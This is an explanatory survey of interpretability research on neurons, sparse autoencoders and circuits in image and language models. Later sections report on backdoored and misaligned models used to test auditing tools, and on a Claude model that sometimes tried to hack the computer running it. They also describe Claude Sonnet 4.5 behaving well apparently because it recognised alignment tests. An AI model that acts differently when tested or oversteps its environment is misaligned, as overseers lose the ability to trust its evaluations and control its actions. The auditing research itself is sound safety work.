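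Part of the answer is that the studies looked at different layers. Zimmermann's team drew GoogLeNet's units from the ends of its nine "inception blocks", which run from near the input to near the output, so only about a ninth of the sampled units would have come from the last block. If units in the first eight blocks scored 90 per cent and those in the last scored 50, the average would still be nearly 86 per cent. A network could therefore score higher than others overall even if the units in its last layer were very hard to interpret. The automated study found that scores across models rose through most of a network's depth and then dropped in the last tenth.

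The sampling rule may also have given GoogLeNet an advantage. The team's samples from the newer convolutional networks included units in normalization layers, which only rescale activations and which the automated study found less readable than convolutional layers. But the sampling rule can't be the whole explanation, because GoogLeNet still ranked first in the automated study, which scored every layer of each model except the first and last.

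The two sides also judged neurons by different standards. The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars scores high on the two-image test, because a participant who sees nine photographs of cats and cars can easily choose a cat over a teapot. Cammarata and his colleagues had counted the same neuron as a failure because it responds to more than one kind of object. GoogLeNet could therefore be full of neurons that each respond to several recognizable things, and score well on the first standard but badly on the second.

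With better tools, researchers can learn more about a unit than the participants could. Participants saw only 18 images and had no information about how the rest of the network used the unit. Few of them would have guessed from photographs that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, which Cammarata's team concluded after a much closer study. The 2023 paper also raises the possibility that the models are already interpretable and that researchers haven't yet found the right way to explain them.

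The scores also depend on which activations are counted. Cammarata's highest figure for language models, about 97 per cent, covers only strong activations, and the 80 per cent in the human study came from the most extreme photographs available. Human scores fell as soon as the test photographs became milder. This fits Cammarata's theory that neurons come to respond to things related to their main feature. Someone who has seen nine pictures of the *Titanic* won't guess that a steam engine also excites the neuron a little. But superposition would cause the same drop, because unrelated features also show up in weak activations, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two theories.

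Both findings can therefore be true. GoogLeNet may have units in most of its layers whose most strongly activating images are easy to recognize, and a last layer in which few neurons make sense. This doesn't explain why ConvNeXt and the vision transformers didn't do better overall. Someone could investigate by giving participants the two-image task for each layer of both the original InceptionV1 and Cammarata's retrained version, with photographs that activate units weakly as well as strongly, and a baseline for each network. The harder version of the 2023 test covered only the two ResNets, so it doesn't show whether GoogLeNet still leads at weaker activations.

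### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

In the first large measurement of language models, readability appeared to fall with model size. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how the scoring worked. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation, such as "words about weather". A second model then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one about 0. This tested whether the explanation predicted when the neuron was active, but not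 how the neuron affected the model's output. The team also had a test for that effect, which replaced the real activations in the model with the predicted ones, but it was too expensive to use widely.

Just over a thousand neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Neurons in later layers scored lower. When the team applied the method to models of different sizes, scores fell as the explained model grew. Atkinson and Feucht's summary says they "plummet". OpenAI suggested that the later layers of larger models might be harder to explain.

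This is the most direct evidence that neurons become less readable with size, but the score depends on the explainer as well as the neuron. Bills and colleagues used the same explainer as the explained model grew, and found that a stronger explainer raised the scores. Even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so a low score may mean either that a neuron has no simple explanation or that GPT-4 missed one. Cammarata used better tools on recent models and got much higher figures. These aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with the idea that the explainers of 2023 were partly responsible for the low scores.

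Another of their experiments suggests that studying neurons one at a time was also part of the problem. They searched one layer for multi-neuron patterns that GPT-4 could explain well. These patterns scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The search picked patterns because they were easy to explain, so the result doesn't show that the model makes much use of them.

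### Features that appear at 410 million parameters

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) found what looks like the opposite trend in Pythia, a family of ten open language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the largest model's activations for about 26,000 exam questions. Another language model labeled the autoencoder's features, and the researchers kept those whose labels did well in a check. They then counted how many of these features were active in each smaller model.

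| Pythia model | Share of labelled features active |
|---|---|
| 160 million parameters and below | Under 5% |
| 410 million | About 95% |
| 2.8 billion and above | Over 98% |

Taken at face value, these results show recognizable features appearing almost all at once between 160 and 410 million parameters, across subjects as different as physics and philosophy. That would fit the rising part of Olah's curve.

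However, the features come from the 12-billion-parameter model. The researchers looked for them in each smaller model by rotating its activations to line up as closely as possible with those of the largest. A small model could have readable features of its own and still score near zero because they don't match the largest model's. The fit was good for every model by one measure, but by another, which compares pairs of questions, it was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply from 410 million parameters on, just where the features appear. The autoencoder also allowed only one active feature per question, so if a poor fit made it keep selecting the same few features, all the others would look absent.

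The features are few and broad. At most 211 of the autoencoder's 512 entries were active during training, and the check on each label used only ten passages. One feature earned a perfect score under the label "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis", which may be accurate but combines more than one idea. The experiment is decent evidence that Pythia models from 410 million parameters up sort exam questions in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence on whether a person could read the larger ones more easily, and it can't show any change in larger models because the count is already near its maximum at 410 million.

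### From millions of parameters to trillions

The models in the 2023 human study had between 7 and 89 million parameters. The largest language models today have over ten thousand times as many as the largest of these. Zimmermann and his colleagues couldn't test the biggest image model of their day, with 22 billion parameters, because its makers hadn't released it. They thought it unlikely that testing more models would change their finding. That may be right for image classifiers, but readability staying flat up to 89 million parameters is weak evidence about models with trillions.

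GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ by 82 million parameters, but also by eight years of changes in design and training. Pythia avoids this problem because its ten models share a training recipe, but Sawmya and colleagues measured how much the small models resemble the largest. A better experiment would use the same modern explainer on each Pythia model's own neurons and test the explanations on weak activations as well as strong ones.

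For image models, these studies are evidence against the idea that scale alone makes single units more readable, but they don't show that it makes them less readable. The decline they found is associated with accuracy, and in the one clean comparison of two sizes, the larger model's units were more readable. For language models, the 2023 result suggests that readability falls with size, but it relied on weak tools.

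All of these scores are also averages over single units or features, so they don't reflect how many a person would have to read. inneratom-ai found that larger language models need a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons for each token. Scores could therefore stay the same as models grow, even though understanding the models would take more work.

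## Can single neurons of current language models be read?

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field switched to sparse autoencoders. Three studies from 2026 make a case for going back to neurons. Older work mostly looked for a common feature in the texts that activate a neuron. The new studies also look at how the neuron affects the rest of the model, and by that standard neurons look much easier to interpret.

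### A gate, a value and a fixed vector

Each neuron in the credit-scoring example computed one total and output zero if the total was negative. In many current language models, including Llama and Qwen, a neuron computes two totals, the gate and the value. It computes both from the model's running state, a list of several thousand numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The neuron's activation is

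activation = S(gate) × value, where S(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

The function S leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron fires, meaning that it has a strong activation, and the value controls the sign. The neuron then adds its activation multiplied by w to the running state. Here w is the neuron's output vector, a list of numbers that stays the same whatever the input. These four cases use invented numbers:

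| Gate | Value | Activation | Added to the running state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 5.72 × w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −5.72 × w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.28 × w |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | 0.28 × w |

A neuron activates strongly only when its gate is open, but the activation can be positive or negative. Adding w and subtracting it can push the model towards quite different words, so Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, and estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function.

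In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the running state has 4,096 dimensions, and each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons. About 459,000 neurons therefore write into the same 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors expects superposition in the running state but not in the neurons, and points out that a method for splitting a network's weights into working parts found fewer active parts in these layers than there were neurons. If the neurons were doing many more jobs than there are neurons, one would expect the method to find more parts than neurons.

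### Reading what a neuron writes

A researcher sees only a sample of the endless texts that might activate a neuron, but the neuron's output vector is fixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behavior. On this view, each neuron is a small steering vector that the model applies to itself when the context activates the neuron.

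Nobody can read a list of 4,096 numbers directly, so Shone and Dunlap translate it into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens estimates how a small change to the running state at one layer affects what the model goes on to say, averaged over many positions in many texts. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt this average, and describes an improved lens that mostly discards them.

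Shone and Dunlap used the original lens when they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Earlier studies had suggested that each layer might have its own code. If the code is nearly the same throughout, researchers can compare neurons in different layers without translating between them.

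The 1 per cent figure doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron can add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, and so never add both at once. The lens is also meant to find concepts that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues think these are a small part of what goes on inside a model, and that much more of it is automatic processing. If a neuron contributes one concept that has a name and something else that no word captures, the lens could miss the second.

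A vector's meaning may depend on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks at different strengths. A neuron also adds the same vector at different strengths, but the J-lens couldn't reveal an effect like this. The lens is linear, so doubling a vector doubles every word's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

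Hewitt trained the vector to behave this way, so the experiment shows that models can respond to one direction in several ways, but not that they respond to their own neurons like that. Hewitt doesn't accept that such vectors are less natural than vectors produced by other methods, and asks anyone who thinks so to define "natural". Researchers can test part of this dispute by switching a neuron off in a text where it fires and seeing what the model stops doing, which measures the neuron's effect at the strength the model actually used. Shone and Dunlap used both the lens and tests of this kind.

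### John the Ripper and John the Evangelist

Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated contexts. It fires when the model has to name John the Ripper, a well-known password-cracking tool, and when it has to name the writer of the fourth Gospel. Someone who compared only the two prompts, and not what the neuron adds, would call it polysemantic.

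It does so with a negative activation. Suppose the gate is 2 and the value −1.5 in the password prompt, and 3 and −1 in the Gospel prompt. The activations are then −2.64 and −2.86. In both cases the neuron subtracts w, which makes "John" more likely. The neuron's positive activations are weak because they occur only when the gate is closed.

The older kind of automated description misses this. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) published a description of every neuron in the same model and reported that the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. The description of this neuron doesn't mention John, the one word that connects the two cases. It covers when the neuron activates, and a description can do that well without including the word.

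Whether the neuron has one function or two depends on what someone wants to do with it. Someone who wants the model to output "John" more often needs to know only that the neuron makes "John" more likely, so for that purpose it has one function. But the neuron is a poor detector of questions about password cracking, because it also activates in conversations about the Bible. Knowing that it was active also does little to explain why the model output "John", because the reason lies in what opened the gate, which differed between the two prompts.

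The new studies might get different counts for this neuron. Shone and Dunlap count the concepts a neuron adds, which gives one for this neuron. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's firings both by the neurons that drive it and by those that use its output, so the password and Gospel cases could be two groups.

The "John" neuron also helps to explain how a model might recall more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before the model gets a fact wrong, which had been one of the main arguments against studying neurons singly. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. To recall who wrote the fourth Gospel, the model might combine the "John" neuron with others for apostles or authorship, and reuse each of them for other facts. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from a thousand, so a model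 that stores facts in combinations needn't run out of neurons or use the same neuron for unrelated concepts. However, nobody can find or delete a fact stored this way using one neuron alone.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that carry out an identifiable step of computation. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University and the research lab Transluce, asked how many neurons it takes to explain one behavior, subject–verb agreement, and whether sparse autoencoders can explain it with fewer features. The model receives the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and has to assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". Each sentence is paired with one that needs the other verb form. The researchers chose the circuits using 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs.

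The test relies on ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what changes. Arora and colleagues fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, then measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. Call this preference m. Their two scores are

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing working)

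completeness = (m with everything except the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing working)

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Suppose the whole model gives "have" a 4-point lead, which falls to 0 when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.8 points and the rest of the model alone gives 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A high completeness score would mean that other parts of the model can also do the job, even if the circuit can do it alone.

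In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favored autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues trace the difference in results to two choices.

- Earlier researchers had measured a layer's output after its neurons had added their vectors together. Each number in that output mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Measuring the activations before the mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.
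- To decide which neurons belong in a circuit, most researchers had estimated each neuron's influence by changing activations in small steps and adding up the gradients, which is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced the model's curved functions with straight-line approximations that are accurate for the sentence in question, so they could compute each neuron's influence in one pass. This closed the remaining gap.

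The researchers used the approximation only to choose the neurons. They ran the final tests on the original model, and the findings also held when they chose the circuit without the partner sentences.

Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, so a circuit built from them doesn't need the uninterpretable "error" term that makes up for an autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions.

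However, a small circuit isn't necessarily a readable one. Someone could know which 200 neurons choose the verb and still be unable to say what each contributes. The same paper goes further in a second case, where the model has to complete a sentence like "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires identifying the state as Texas before answering Austin. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering their activations. These neurons revealed a step of reasoning that the model hadn't written down. But grammar and geography are tidy subjects, so the two cases provide little evidence about the other things a model does.

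### Imitating a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues tried to describe neurons well enough to predict them. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, and first tested how many neuron activations the model needs. For every token, in every layer, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the selected experts to zero. This raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent.

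Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers checked the descriptions in several ways, including these:

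| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% correct |
| Predict the neuron's activation on each token, then use the predictions in place of the real activations | Recovers 73% of the damage that could be restored |
| Write a text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a sample of 10 billion tokens |

The middle test is the most informative because it checks the neuron's effect on the model. If removing a neuron adds 0.010 to the loss on some set of texts, and a prediction could undo at most 0.008 of that, then recovering 73 per cent means undoing about 0.006. The result covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect. They estimate that these are roughly the top 3 per cent and bottom 3 per cent of a neuron's range of activations.

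### Easy texts and weak activations

Telling the texts that activate a neuron most strongly from random text is fairly easy. A judge who knows only that the *Titanic* neuron relates to ships would do well, since few random passages mention ships. The judge would do much worse if the other passages were about the *Lusitania*. Even a description that lets a judge reach 95 per cent accuracy could be of little use for finding a neuron's firings in ordinary text. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of the passages with firings and 5 per cent of those without, then in 100,000 passages the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than one in fifty flagged passages would contain a firing.

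A vague description is less likely to pass the tests that involve imitating the neuron and writing new texts, so the case doesn't depend on the 95 per cent figure. But these tests share another weakness, because they mostly concern strong activations and unrelated features tend to show up in weak ones.

Tigges and colleagues answer that the model hardly uses the weak activations, citing the 2.9 per cent figure. Cammarata adds that these activations mostly occur on related things, as with the *Titanic* neuron. Both replies are somewhat persuasive.

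The 92.2 per cent figure, however, excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculate that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons, rather than 7.8 per cent. When they ranked all the neurons together, they had to keep 12 per cent to stay within the same rise in loss. That is still a small minority, so the finding holds in a weaker form.

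An average loss can also hide which tokens are affected. A rise from 2.00 to 2.06 might mean that every token becomes slightly harder to predict, or that 99 tokens in 100 are unaffected and the model gives the remaining one a probability several hundred times lower than before. The difference matters to an auditor looking for rare misbehavior. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring the model's reasoning with activations whose gate and value are both negative. These activations are usually weak, so harder tasks may depend on weak activations more than the average loss suggests.

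Which texts the researchers use matters as much as how far down the range they look. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire's two publications, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to help with surprising behavior in new situations, so a theory that works on familiar text has not yet faced the test that matters. The post lists kinds of text that its author would like to see tried:

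- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself;
- strings of random words;
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize in training;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

Shone and Dunlap cite a precedent for this worry, a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things will seem to respond to only one of them in any collection of texts that leaves out the other. The text-writing test partly addresses this, since the agents wrote texts that weren't in the sample and activated the neurons even more strongly. But the agents were looking for more of what the description already covered. To find something else the neuron responds to, someone would have to search for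 texts that activate it but don't fit the description.

Mixture-of-experts models have a version of this problem because a component called the router decides which tokens each expert receives. A neuron that receives only tokens from recipes will look as if it specializes in food, even if it would respond just as strongly to a legal contract. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple grouping method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the problem may be smaller there. Dense models like Llama 3.1 8B have no router, so every neuron receives every token.

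### Learning more than the prompt shows

testingthewaters proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt. The "John" neuron doesn't meet it in the Gospel case. Anyone who sees a question about the author of the fourth Gospel already expects the model to say "John".

In their work on applications, Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons, with no labeled examples or further training. The selection was based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neuron, and J-lens readings of its outputs. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering the model with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained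 methods.

The "John" neuron would lead us to expect that difference. Steering uses only what a neuron writes, which is fairly clean, while detection depends on when the neuron fires, which can include unrelated contexts. The neurons' mixed triggers may not be the whole reason, though, because a trained classifier has also seen examples of exactly what it should catch.

The most useful results concern models with hidden behaviors. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. Some retrained models had backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular cue. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, or had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors, and the retraining had largely reused functions that the neurons already had.

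Researchers also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. These models do badly on questions about it, so someone who read only the prompts and answers could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone. In this case, examining the neurons added information that the text couldn't show, because with most of the methods tested, the knowledge still appeared to be there, hidden by a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. But researchers had deliberately given all of these models a known peculiarity, so the auditing methods haven't yet been shown to work on a flaw that nobody planted.

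## Do readable parts add up to an explanation of the whole model?

Even if Cammarata is right that nine in ten neuron poles in a large language model have one main job, the model may still have too many parts for anyone to follow. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes the usual plan in interpretability as explaining what each component does, then combining those explanations into an account of the model's behavior. Readable neurons help with explaining the components, but whether a person can combine the explanations depends partly on how many neurons contribute to each prediction. Tigges and colleagues had measured that number in only one model.

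### Counting the neurons behind one token

In November 2026, inneratom-ai measured the smallest share of its neurons that each of 23 open models could use per token without its loss rising by more than 2.9 per cent, the limit Tigges and colleagues had used. The models had 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four dense families, the share fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest.

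That sounds like good news for anyone who wants to read large models, but the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest:

36 × (21.5 / 37.9) = 36 × 0.57 ≈ 20

It therefore needs about 20 times as many neurons for each token. The same pattern is weaker in the other families. They also cover narrower ranges of size, so the last column gives the estimated rise for each doubling in parameters.

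| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Total rise | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

The number of neurons behind one token grows more slowly than the model does, so Sarkar's argument from parameter counts overstates the problem. But even the smallest Gemma 3 has far too many for a person to read through. If each neuron had a ten-word description, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about nine hours to read the descriptions for one token in that model, and about 190 hours in the largest.

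A person working eight hours a day could read a description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model in about four months. These descriptions would explain neurons individually, but not how they work together. The model has 62 layers of about 21,500 neurons each, so any two neighboring layers have about 460 million pairs of neurons that might interact.

The count may overstate what a person needs to know, because the test requires the remaining neurons to preserve the model's probabilities for every possible next token. A narrower question can take fewer neurons to answer. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to explain a choice between "has" and "have". They also held the other neurons at their average activations, whereas setting neurons to zero removes any steady background contribution they make.

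The 2.9 per cent limit is also usually stricter for larger models, because they tend to have lower losses. They have to stay closer to their original predictions, which could raise their counts. For a model with a loss of 3, the limit allows a rise of 0.087, but for one with a loss of 2 it allows only 0.058. There is a case for this strictness, because the last reductions in loss take far more computation to achieve. Bushnaq (2024), an interpretability researcher, points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this makes a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

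Mixture-of-experts models seem easier to explain because they run fewer neurons at a time, but explaining the whole model would also require interpreting the idle experts. By inneratom-ai's recount, the mixture-of-experts model that Tigges and colleagues studied needs 12 to 18 per cent of its active neurons, depending on the ranking method. That is roughly 550 to 830 per layer, compared with about 4,600 per layer in the largest Gemma 3.

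Those experts may be harder to interpret than they seem, because the way the router sorts tokens can make neurons look more selective than they are. Researchers disagree about what routers sort by. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites studies that link routing to a token's identity and cast doubt on the idea that experts specialize in subjects.

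### The reception of "already clean"

One researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire.

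The published criticism is mostly about what would follow if the essay were right. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton said it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. According to the International Business Times' summary, Nanda objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata himself has said that the news isn't a full solution.

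Nanda's complaint has some support in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, which lists five tests that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning. The "John" neuron from Llama 3.1 8B shows how much depends on the choice:

| Test | Does the "John" neuron pass? |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | No, it fires for a password tool and a Gospel |
| It reliably detects one concept | No |
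| It has a short description | Yes, "makes 'John' more likely" |
| It plays one causal role | Yes, on the evidence so far |
| Nobody can split it into smaller parts | Doubtful, since the two contexts could count separately |

Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent could therefore be much higher or lower under another test. inneratom-ai plan to test it with a labeling study. Their post, *LLMs are not already clean*, counts neurons per token, which doesn't measure whether each neuron has one job, so despite its title it doesn't refute his central claim. It does undermine the hope that clean neurons would make a large model easy to follow.

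### Looking for fewer parts

If a model has too many neurons to explain, a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, might find a better set of parts. Sparse autoencoders appeal partly because they give a much shorter list of active parts for each token. Those in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describe one layer of Gemma 2 2B with 80 to 320 entries per token. At that rate, all 26 layers would need about 2,000 to 8,000 entries per token.

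Researchers first used autoencoders to find features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small transformers, then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. More recently, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used an autoencoder to investigate why its Claude Mythos Preview model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. It found active features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure.

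When Anthropic blocked the security-risk and unsafe-code features, the model became more aggressive. The features seem to have been part of reasoning that restrained it, such as "this is a risk, so I shouldn't do it". Their labels were probably right about the subject, but someone with only the labels would have predicted the opposite effect.

Features can also be vaguer than they first appear. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God", which might activate on any awe-inspiring text or on text with no logical connection to God.

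### Different seeds, different features

If an autoencoder recovers the model's own parts, it should find the same ones each time it is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. Of the 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30 per cent appeared under different seeds. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

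Later work makes the 30 per cent look less damaging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Individual unstable features had little effect, but groups of them covered the same region of the activations from one run to the next.

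A small example shows how runs can agree about a region and disagree about the features in it. Take two patterns, A and B, and an activation equal to 3A + B. One autoencoder might learn A and B themselves, while another learns their sum and their difference. The second would describe the activation as

2 × (A + B) + 1 × (A − B) = 3A + B

Both descriptions are exact, so accuracy can't decide between them. But an analyst would write different labels for the two lists of parts.

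The stable features may be enough for an auditor who cares only about the broad workings of a model. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, such as an unusual string, but the trigger for a backdoor may be that sort of detail.

### How well random parts score

On real models, nobody knows the true list of features to check against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own, in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They measured how well autoencoders rebuilt these activations with

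explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

In their more realistic version, some features were active on about one input in 16 and others on about one in 300,000. Four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, normally a decent score. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

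The autoencoders did so well with so few features because, in this set-up, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the task isn't impossible in principle. But real features vary enormously in frequency, and the researchers had also given the autoencoders the correct number of features, which nobody knows for a real model.

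The same team then tested the standard measures on real models by limiting what some autoencoders could learn. In one version, the pattern each entry adds back was random and fixed. In another, random fixed weights determined what activated each entry. A less restrictive version let the patterns change during training but kept them close to their random starting points. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders.

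| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are stronger evidence about the measures than about the features. An autoencoder that scores 0.90 for interpretability may have learned something real, but the score isn't evidence of that if a partly random autoencoder scores 0.87. The gentler baseline is also less random than it sounds, because it required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting pattern, so training could still determine up to 36 per cent of a pattern's squared length.

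Neurons should be checked the same way. In 2017, Bau and colleagues ran this kind of control on image models by mixing each layer's units together, and found far fewer detectors among the mixtures. For language models, someone could put random mixtures of neurons through Tigges and colleagues' tests and count how many pass. Neurons have one advantage here because they don't come from a second training run.

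### Tracing one prompt at a time

Features or neurons explain a model's behavior only once researchers know how they affect one another. Anthropic's researchers try to work this out for one prompt at a time using circuit tracing, the method that revealed Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for adding 36 and 59. They replace the model's neurons with features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, then draw a graph of which features influenced which as the model produced its answer.

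Lindsey and colleagues reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and even their successful graphs covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. This is still a real achievement for a model that nobody designed to be read, but the graphs explain much less than a quarter of the model.

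Better features might raise that share, but circuits run through many layers, so the features have to stand in for many layers at once. Inserting a single autoencoder already makes a model perform much worse, as the GPT-4 experiment showed, and Bushnaq warned in 2024 that inserting several could do more damage. The resulting graph would then describe a noticeably weaker model than the original.

### DeepMind gives up on the whole

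Google DeepMind continues to release tools for reading its open models, but its interpretability team has stopped aiming for a near-complete account of a model. Its announcement of a new set of tools, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), still describes the decision-making of language models as "largely opaque".

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of the year, when the goal was to improve reconstruction scores. He learned more after the team began asking what the autoencoders were useful for. They were very good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools such as probes and steering vectors worked better.

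His favorite example of useful work uses a very simple method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, apparently because it recognized them as tests. Researchers took the model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and subtracted its activations on prompts like "you are talking to a real user". They then removed this difference from the model's activations while it ran. The model seemed less aware that it was in a test, and the tests became informative again.

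Nanda calls the new approach "pragmatic". The team picks a goal that matters for safety, finds a task on today's models that stands in for it, and uses that task to test ideas. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for an objective test of their findings.

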